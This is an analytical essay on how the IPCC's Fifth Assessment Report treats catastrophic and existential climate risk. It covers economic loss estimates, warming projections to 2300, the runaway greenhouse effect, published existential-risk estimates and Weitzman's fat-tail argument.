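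AR5's Synthesis Report concludes with high confidence that, without further efforts to limit emissions, and even with adaptation, warming by the end of the century would bring "high to very high risk of severe, widespread and irreversible impacts globally". Its examples are substantial species extinction, food insecurity, limits on ordinary human activities and, in some cases, limited potential to adapt.

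The Fifth Assessment Report's Summary for Policymakers uses strong language for a text that governments approved line by line, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IPCC described climate change as a minor problem. It describes severe harm in many places, but that is different from a collapse of the whole world economy.

### The estimate of economic losses

The economic figures sound much milder. Field and colleagues reported that about 2°C of further warming would cost between 0.2 and 2.0% of the world's income each year. If the economy grows by 2% a year, even the higher figure equals about one year's growth. They also wrote that for most sectors, changes in population, income, technology and other factors would matter more than climate change.

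Field and colleagues called the estimates "incomplete". Many of the studies left out catastrophic changes and tipping points, covered only some economic sectors and relied on disputable assumptions. Few had looked at warming of 3°C or more, and losses accelerate as the world warms. The range also covered only one standard deviation either side of the mean, so it was not meant to include every plausible outcome.

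The Fifth Assessment Report added that losses were "more likely than not to be greater, rather than smaller, than this range". Read strictly, this means the probability of a loss above 2% is more than 50%, and it is odd to publish a range that the true value will probably exceed. The phrase "rather than smaller" suggests a weaker meaning, that if losses fall outside the range, they are more likely to be above it than below it. On either reading, the report told governments that its estimate was more likely to be too low than too high.

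This is the clearest case in AR5 of a central estimate that is conservative by the authors' own account. FEEM's *IPCC issues Report on Climate Risks, Impacts and Adaptation* (2014), a news item from an Italian research institute, gave both the range and the warning. But a number is easier to remember than its faults, and people who quote the 2% alone make the damage look smaller than the authors thought it was.

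AR6 does not give a new range because different methods produced such different results. It notes that some newer estimates are higher than AR5's, and concludes with low confidence that total losses could be greater than earlier estimates suggested.

### Warming to 2300

Most of AR5's projections stop at 2100, but Collins and colleagues also extended the scenarios to 2300. Under the extended RCP8.5, average projected warming for 2281–2300 was 7.8°C above 1986–2005 (range 3.0 to 12.6°C), or roughly 8.4°C above the late nineteenth century. Under RCP2.6, the range was 0.0 to 1.2°C above 1986–2005. AR5 assigned medium confidence to these ranges. AR6's corresponding projection for SSP5-8.5 was 6.6 to 14.1°C above the late nineteenth century. Measured from the same baseline, the lower end of the high-emissions range rose by about 3°C between the two reports.

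AR5's chapter on health describes some of the effects such temperatures would have on people. People cool down by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. The chapter cites a 2010 study by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, who calculated that warming of about 7°C above current temperatures would create small land areas where the human body could not get rid of its own heat. At 11 to 12°C, such areas would include most places where people now live. AR5 warns that work becomes dangerous well before the body reaches this limit.

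The central projection for 2300 under RCP8.5 is enough warming to make parts of the world too hot for people to survive outdoors, and the top of the range is enough to make most inhabited land too hot. AR5 reports the warming projections and these heat thresholds in separate volumes, and few readers are likely to have connected them.

The catastrophic outcomes in AR5 depend on emissions that now look very improbable. In the extended RCP8.5 scenario, forcing reaches about 12 watts per square metre by 2300, and carbon dioxide rises to roughly seven times its pre-industrial level. Sarofim's team put the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts by that date at 20%, so the chance of reaching 12 must be lower. AR5 does not estimate that chance, because it gives no probabilities for any of its scenarios.

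## What the Fifth Assessment Report leaves out and how its silence is read

AR5 gives no probability of human extinction or of a collapse of civilisation, even though it projects warming by 2300 that could make much of the inhabited world dangerously hot. However, a chapter on economics and ethics in its volume on cutting emissions does say that climate change might lead to "a catastrophic collapse of the population" and even to human extinction.

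The chapter gives no estimate of how likely either outcome is, and its only reference for the population collapse is a 2009 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman. The passage is about ethics. Philosophers disagree about the value of a larger or smaller population, and a theory that looks only at average wellbeing would not count a population collapse as bad in itself. The chapter also cites "even a small chance of catastrophe" as one reason why economic methods struggle with climate change, but "small" is not one of the IPCC's defined terms, and the chapter gives no number for it.

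### Harms that combine

AR5 also does not fully cover how one kind of harm makes another worse. Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues (2014) admitted this in *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the volume on impacts. Projections generally covered one sector, such as farming or health, and left out its effects on other sectors. Most also included only changes in the average climate, not changes in extreme weather.

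The chapter gives examples of what such projections miss. Farmers in some dry regions have survived droughts by pumping groundwater, and they will be more exposed to drought once they have used it up. A bad harvest in one country can raise food prices and cause hunger in another. Extreme weather can knock out electricity, water supplies and hospitals at the same time. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that researchers had not yet quantified many important interactions, and concluded with high confidence that "some key risks have been overlooked".

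Interactions can also reduce the harm, as when imports make up for a failed harvest. But imports help only if other countries have food to sell and are willing to sell it. A study of one country's harvest can't show whether both conditions would hold.

### The runaway greenhouse effect

A warmer sea gives off more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that causes further warming. This warming is normally limited because a hotter planet also radiates more heat to space. In a runaway greenhouse effect, the air holds so much vapour that the escaping heat reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this limit, it keeps getting hotter. According to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), a review of the physics, the warming would stop only when the surface reached about 1,400 kelvin (roughly 1,130°C). By then the oceans would have evaporated and all life would have died. This happened on Venus,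 and it will probably happen on Earth in about 2 billion years as the sun brightens.

People sometimes quote the IPCC as saying that humans have "virtually no chance" of causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The words come from a concept paper that Anand Patwardhan, Stephen Schneider and Serguei Semenov wrote to help plan AR4. The IPCC's secretariat attached it to a background document for a session in Bali in October 2009, where governments were planning AR5. The quotation is therefore the opinion of three experts rather than a finding of AR5, and their paper cites no study for it. The table of nine abrupt or irreversible changes in AR5's physical science volume does not include a runaway greenhouse effect.

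Even so, the three experts were probably right. The 2012 review concluded that almost all the evidence suggests carbon dioxide could not trigger a full runaway, even in principle. It could not completely rule out a jump to a much hotter climate, because scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

James Hansen was the best-known dissenter. In a passage reproduced in *Is runaway climate change possible?* (2010), he wrote that burning all the reserves of oil, gas and coal would bring "a substantial chance" of a runaway, in which the ice sheets would melt and methane from hydrates would then add to the warming. He later changed his position, and in 2013 he and three co-authors reported that no plausible human-made increase in greenhouse gases could cause a runaway, but that burning all fossil fuels could warm the world by about 16°C. Warming of that size would be a catastrophe even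 if Earth did not become like Venus.

### Why the gap exists

The IPCC assesses published research, and very little of it was about the collapse of whole societies. Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov had recommended concentrating on events that "the literature suggests have a non-negligible chance" of happening. This spares authors from discussing every imaginable disaster, but it also means that a danger nobody has studied is left out just like one that researchers have studied and dismissed.

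The division between Working Groups adds to the problem. Working Group I can estimate the chance of 6°C of warming, but it doesn't assess famines or wars. Working Group II assesses those, mostly by sector and region. Estimating the chance of a global collapse would require combining both groups' work with a theory of how governments and trade break down, and no team was assigned to do that. About ten years before AR5, the concept paper had warned that examining sectors one at a time would not show how they interact.

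The IPCC's rules against giving probabilities for poorly understood processes also discouraged estimating the probability of a global collapse of industrial civilisation. Such a collapse has never happened, so there is no past frequency to base an estimate on.

The IPCC's mandate is a weaker explanation. The concept paper assigned scientists to estimate risks and politicians to decide whether to accept them, so estimating the probability of collapse would have been within the mandate. Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, noted that AR4's government-approved final summary referred to "potentially catastrophic losses" as part of managing the risk.

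Robert Socolow, a Princeton professor who advises policymakers, also found out how AR4 came to omit the probability of high climate sensitivity. The report gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, which leaves a 17% chance of a higher value if the remaining probability is split evenly. AR4 said only that higher values "cannot be excluded", which to Socolow sounded like a stock prospectus describing risks that the company doesn't consider real.

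Socolow asked Martin Manning, one of the leaders of Working Group I's part of AR4, what had happened. Some experts had thought a value above 4.5°C very unlikely, while others had argued that nobody could pin down a probability that far out. Socolow then looked at eleven estimates from the research literature and found a similar split:

| Probability of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C | Number of estimates |
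|---|---|
| 3–9% | 5 |
| 14% | 1 |
| 22–28% | 4 |
| 48% | 1 |

Socolow concluded that groups of experts "will choose silence" about improbable outcomes that they understand poorly, even when the consequences would be severe. He proposed that AR5 say that some of its experts thought the probability was 17% and others 5%, and explain why. AR5 went only part of the way, by stating a limit on the probability of values above 6°C.

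### Two ways to read the silence

Some people find it reassuring that AR5 doesn't warn of extinction or collapse. Their argument has three premises:

1. If such an outcome were at all likely, researchers would have found signs of it.
2. The IPCC's authors would have known about those signs and reported them.
3. They reported none.

Others think the silence tells us nothing, for two reasons:

1. An assessment can report only what researchers have studied.
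2. Hardly anyone has studied extinction or collapse.

The report's silence about a danger should be more reassuring if the IPCC would probably have reported the danger had it been real. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious. If the IPCC would report a serious danger nine times out of ten, its silence should lower that estimate to about 1%. If it would do so only two times out of ten, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

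AR5's silence is therefore good evidence against a runaway greenhouse effect. Physicists have studied it for decades, and the calculation doesn't depend on politics. The silence is also fairly good evidence that warming this century will not end farming worldwide, because AR5 reviewed many projections of harvests and such a result would have been hard to miss.

The Fifth Assessment Report's silence is poor evidence about whether hunger, war and failing trade could together cause a collapse. The report states with high confidence that it overlooks some key risks of this kind. The number of experts involved matters less than it seems to, because someone who knows how glaciers melt has no special knowledge of whether governments survive a famine.

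At least two of the report's authors, Jotzo and Stern, did not consider the risk of catastrophic impacts negligible. Both worked on the volume about cutting emissions, and their newspaper-style article *IPCC: emissions cuts are about ethics as well as economics* described the risk as "perhaps small, but we do not know how small".

A lack of research on collapse doesn't make collapse probable, though people who say that nobody has studied it sometimes treat it as probable. *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this distinction. We can't use a model that leaves out war and mass migration to estimate how likely they are to bring down a society, but the post adds that this is not a good reason to think the risk of collapse is very high.

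### Estimates from writers on existential risk

Philosophers who study existential catastrophe define it as human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A famine that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation eventually recovered.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. He used the IPCC's "likely" range for climate sensitivity and stressed that much higher values are still possible. But he found no convincing way for even extreme warming to kill everyone, so his estimate has to allow for effects nobody has foreseen.

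80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, thinks climate change is more dangerous for what it might set off, such as nuclear war, than for its direct effects. A reader's comment on its *Climate change problem profile* quotes a guess of "something like 1 in 1,000" for this indirect contribution. In the profile, 80,000 Hours considered nuclear war and pandemics more than ten times as likely to cause extinction.

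The most detailed case for a low estimate is John Halstead's *Climate change & longtermism* (2022). Halstead argued that warming above 6°C had become less likely than scientists used to think, and that even extreme warming would not destroy agriculture worldwide, though it would do great harm to the poorest countries. He also judged that known tipping points would not cause human extinction.

| Source | Outcome | Probability |
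|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change within a century | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, as quoted | Extinction through other dangers that climate change worsens | Something like 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction as a direct result of climate change | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe as an indirect result | Best guess about 1 in 100,000 |

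Halstead's argument is stronger than an appeal to the IPCC's silence because it goes through the possible causes of extinction one at a time. Its weakness is that combinations of causes are hard to list. The most important step is from a damaged climate to a nuclear war, which climate scientists can't say much about.

In 2025, a blogger's *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* concluded that the danger of extinction was negligible and noted that 19 experts had reviewed the report. One commenter agreed with the general direction but objected that this kind of reasoning can't justify more than 99.9% confidence. The objection is a good one. If there is a 1% chance that Halstead's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the real risk in that case is 1%, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's best guess.

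In research published since 2022, the new scenarios for AR7 make extreme warming look less likely, but the ETH Zurich preprint makes it look more likely for any given level of emissions.

### The case that the danger is understated

In *What Lies Beneath* (2018), published by a small Australian think tank, climate campaigner David Spratt and former fossil fuel executive Ian Dunlop accused the IPCC of understating existential risk. They argued that scientists' reticence and the need for consensus had kept the worst possibilities out of the IPCC's reports. In their view, a society facing a threat to its existence should plan around the worst case, because it can't learn from its mistake.

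That is a sound principle for planning, but it doesn't show that the worst case is likely. Much of their evidence about the IPCC is the same evidence used to support the least-drama hypothesis, and it has the same limits. In 2019 they published a scenario in which civilisation was breaking down by 2050. Many news outlets reported it as a prediction, and climate scientists who reviewed it found much of it poorly supported.

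In *Climate Endgame*, a better-known argument published in a scientific journal, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They did not estimate its probability. They proposed research on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could reinforce one another, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. One of them, Kristie Ebi, had been an editor of AR5's volume on impacts, so the complaint did not come only from outsiders.

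Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to study the risk of losing a tenth or more of the world's population, as well as the risk of extinction. Such a loss could be much more likely than extinction, and Halstead's low estimates are compatible with it. The two camps disagree partly because they are talking about different disasters.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios, but thought that scientists and the public already gave them a lot of attention. As evidence, they pointed to how often AR6's volume on impacts used the two highest emission scenarios. They also warned that exaggerating the likelihood of calamity has done harm.

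In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. Their argument is stronger on this point, because a study can use SSP5-8.5 to project wheat yields in a hot world without examining whether its institutions would collapse. Burgess and colleagues showed that researchers often study high emissions, but such studies don't necessarily examine collapse.

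In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke also disputed the claim that the world is on track for as much as 3.9°C of warming by 2100. That figure is high as an expectation, but it is also the top of Hausfather's 2026 range for a continuation of existing policies, so it is not absurd as an upper end. Pielke objected as well to using catastrophic scenarios to motivate political action. The abstract of "Climate Endgame" does suggest that such research could "help galvanize action", and researchers who choose a topic for that reason will find it harder to persuade sceptics that they would publish a reassuring answer.

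Others have since taken up parts of this programme. In January 2025, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and the University of Exeter warned in *Planetary Solvency* that climate shocks could halve the world economy between 2070 and 2090 if governments did not act. Actuaries assess what could ruin an insurer as well as what it should expect to pay, and they think governments should assess climate risk in the same way.

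The IPCC's outline for AR7 also gives Working Group I a whole chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events. That chapter will cover the physical side of the problem, so there may still be no volume that covers how a damaged climate could lead to a collapsing society.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

Even a small change in the probability of an extreme outcome can greatly change the expected loss. In this invented example, climate change costs 3% of the world's income in the ordinary case and 50% in an extreme case:

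| Chance of the extreme case | Loss from the ordinary case | Loss from the extreme case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 0.00% | 3.00% |
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.50% | 3.47% |
| 5% | 2.85% | 2.50% | 5.35% |
| 7% | 2.79% | 3.50% | 6.29% |
| 17% | 2.49% | 8.50% | 10.99% |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. Raising the probability of the extreme case from 5% to 7% adds 0.94 percentage points to the expected loss, about as much as raising the ordinary loss by a third, from 3% to 4%. The expected loss doubles if the probability of the extreme case rises from 5% to 17%, the two values Socolow wanted AR5's authors to discuss, although the most likely outcome stays the same.

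Weitzman argued in the 2009 paper that the tail could dominate the calculation completely, depending on how fast the probabilities shrink. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they soon shrink so fast that the far end hardly matters, while in a fat-tailed one they shrink slowly. If each doubling of warming cuts the probability to an eighth but multiplies the damage by sixteen, each doubling adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If the damage only quadruples, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total stays finite.

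Weitzman gave reasons to expect the dangerous combination:

1. Scientists have little evidence about how the climate responds to very large changes, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. This extra uncertainty makes the tail fat.
2. Losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is. In the formula that economists commonly use, the hurt grows without limit as income approaches zero.
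3. When the two are multiplied, the expected harm is infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem" and did not take the infinity literally. The theorem showed that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change may depend mostly on its assumptions about catastrophes. In BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, Weitzman's co-author on *Climate Shock* wrote that such improbable outcomes "may well dwarf all else".

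William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people's dread of ruin has no upper limit. By the same reasoning, a society would also have to spend without limit against every other remote danger with a fat tail, which none could afford. Warming takes decades, so governments that saw the climate heading for an extreme outcome would have some time to respond, though less if the carbon dioxide is already in the air or an ice sheet is retreating.

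Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that the harm from even the worst catastrophe should have some finite value. The expected loss is then finite too, and a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one. The case for spending then depends on how much damage extreme warming would do. If the extreme case in the table cost 10% of income instead of 50%, raising its chance from 5% to 17% would lift the expected loss only from 3.35% to 4.19%. AR5's incomplete estimate of economic losses offered little help in choosing between figures like 10% and 50%.
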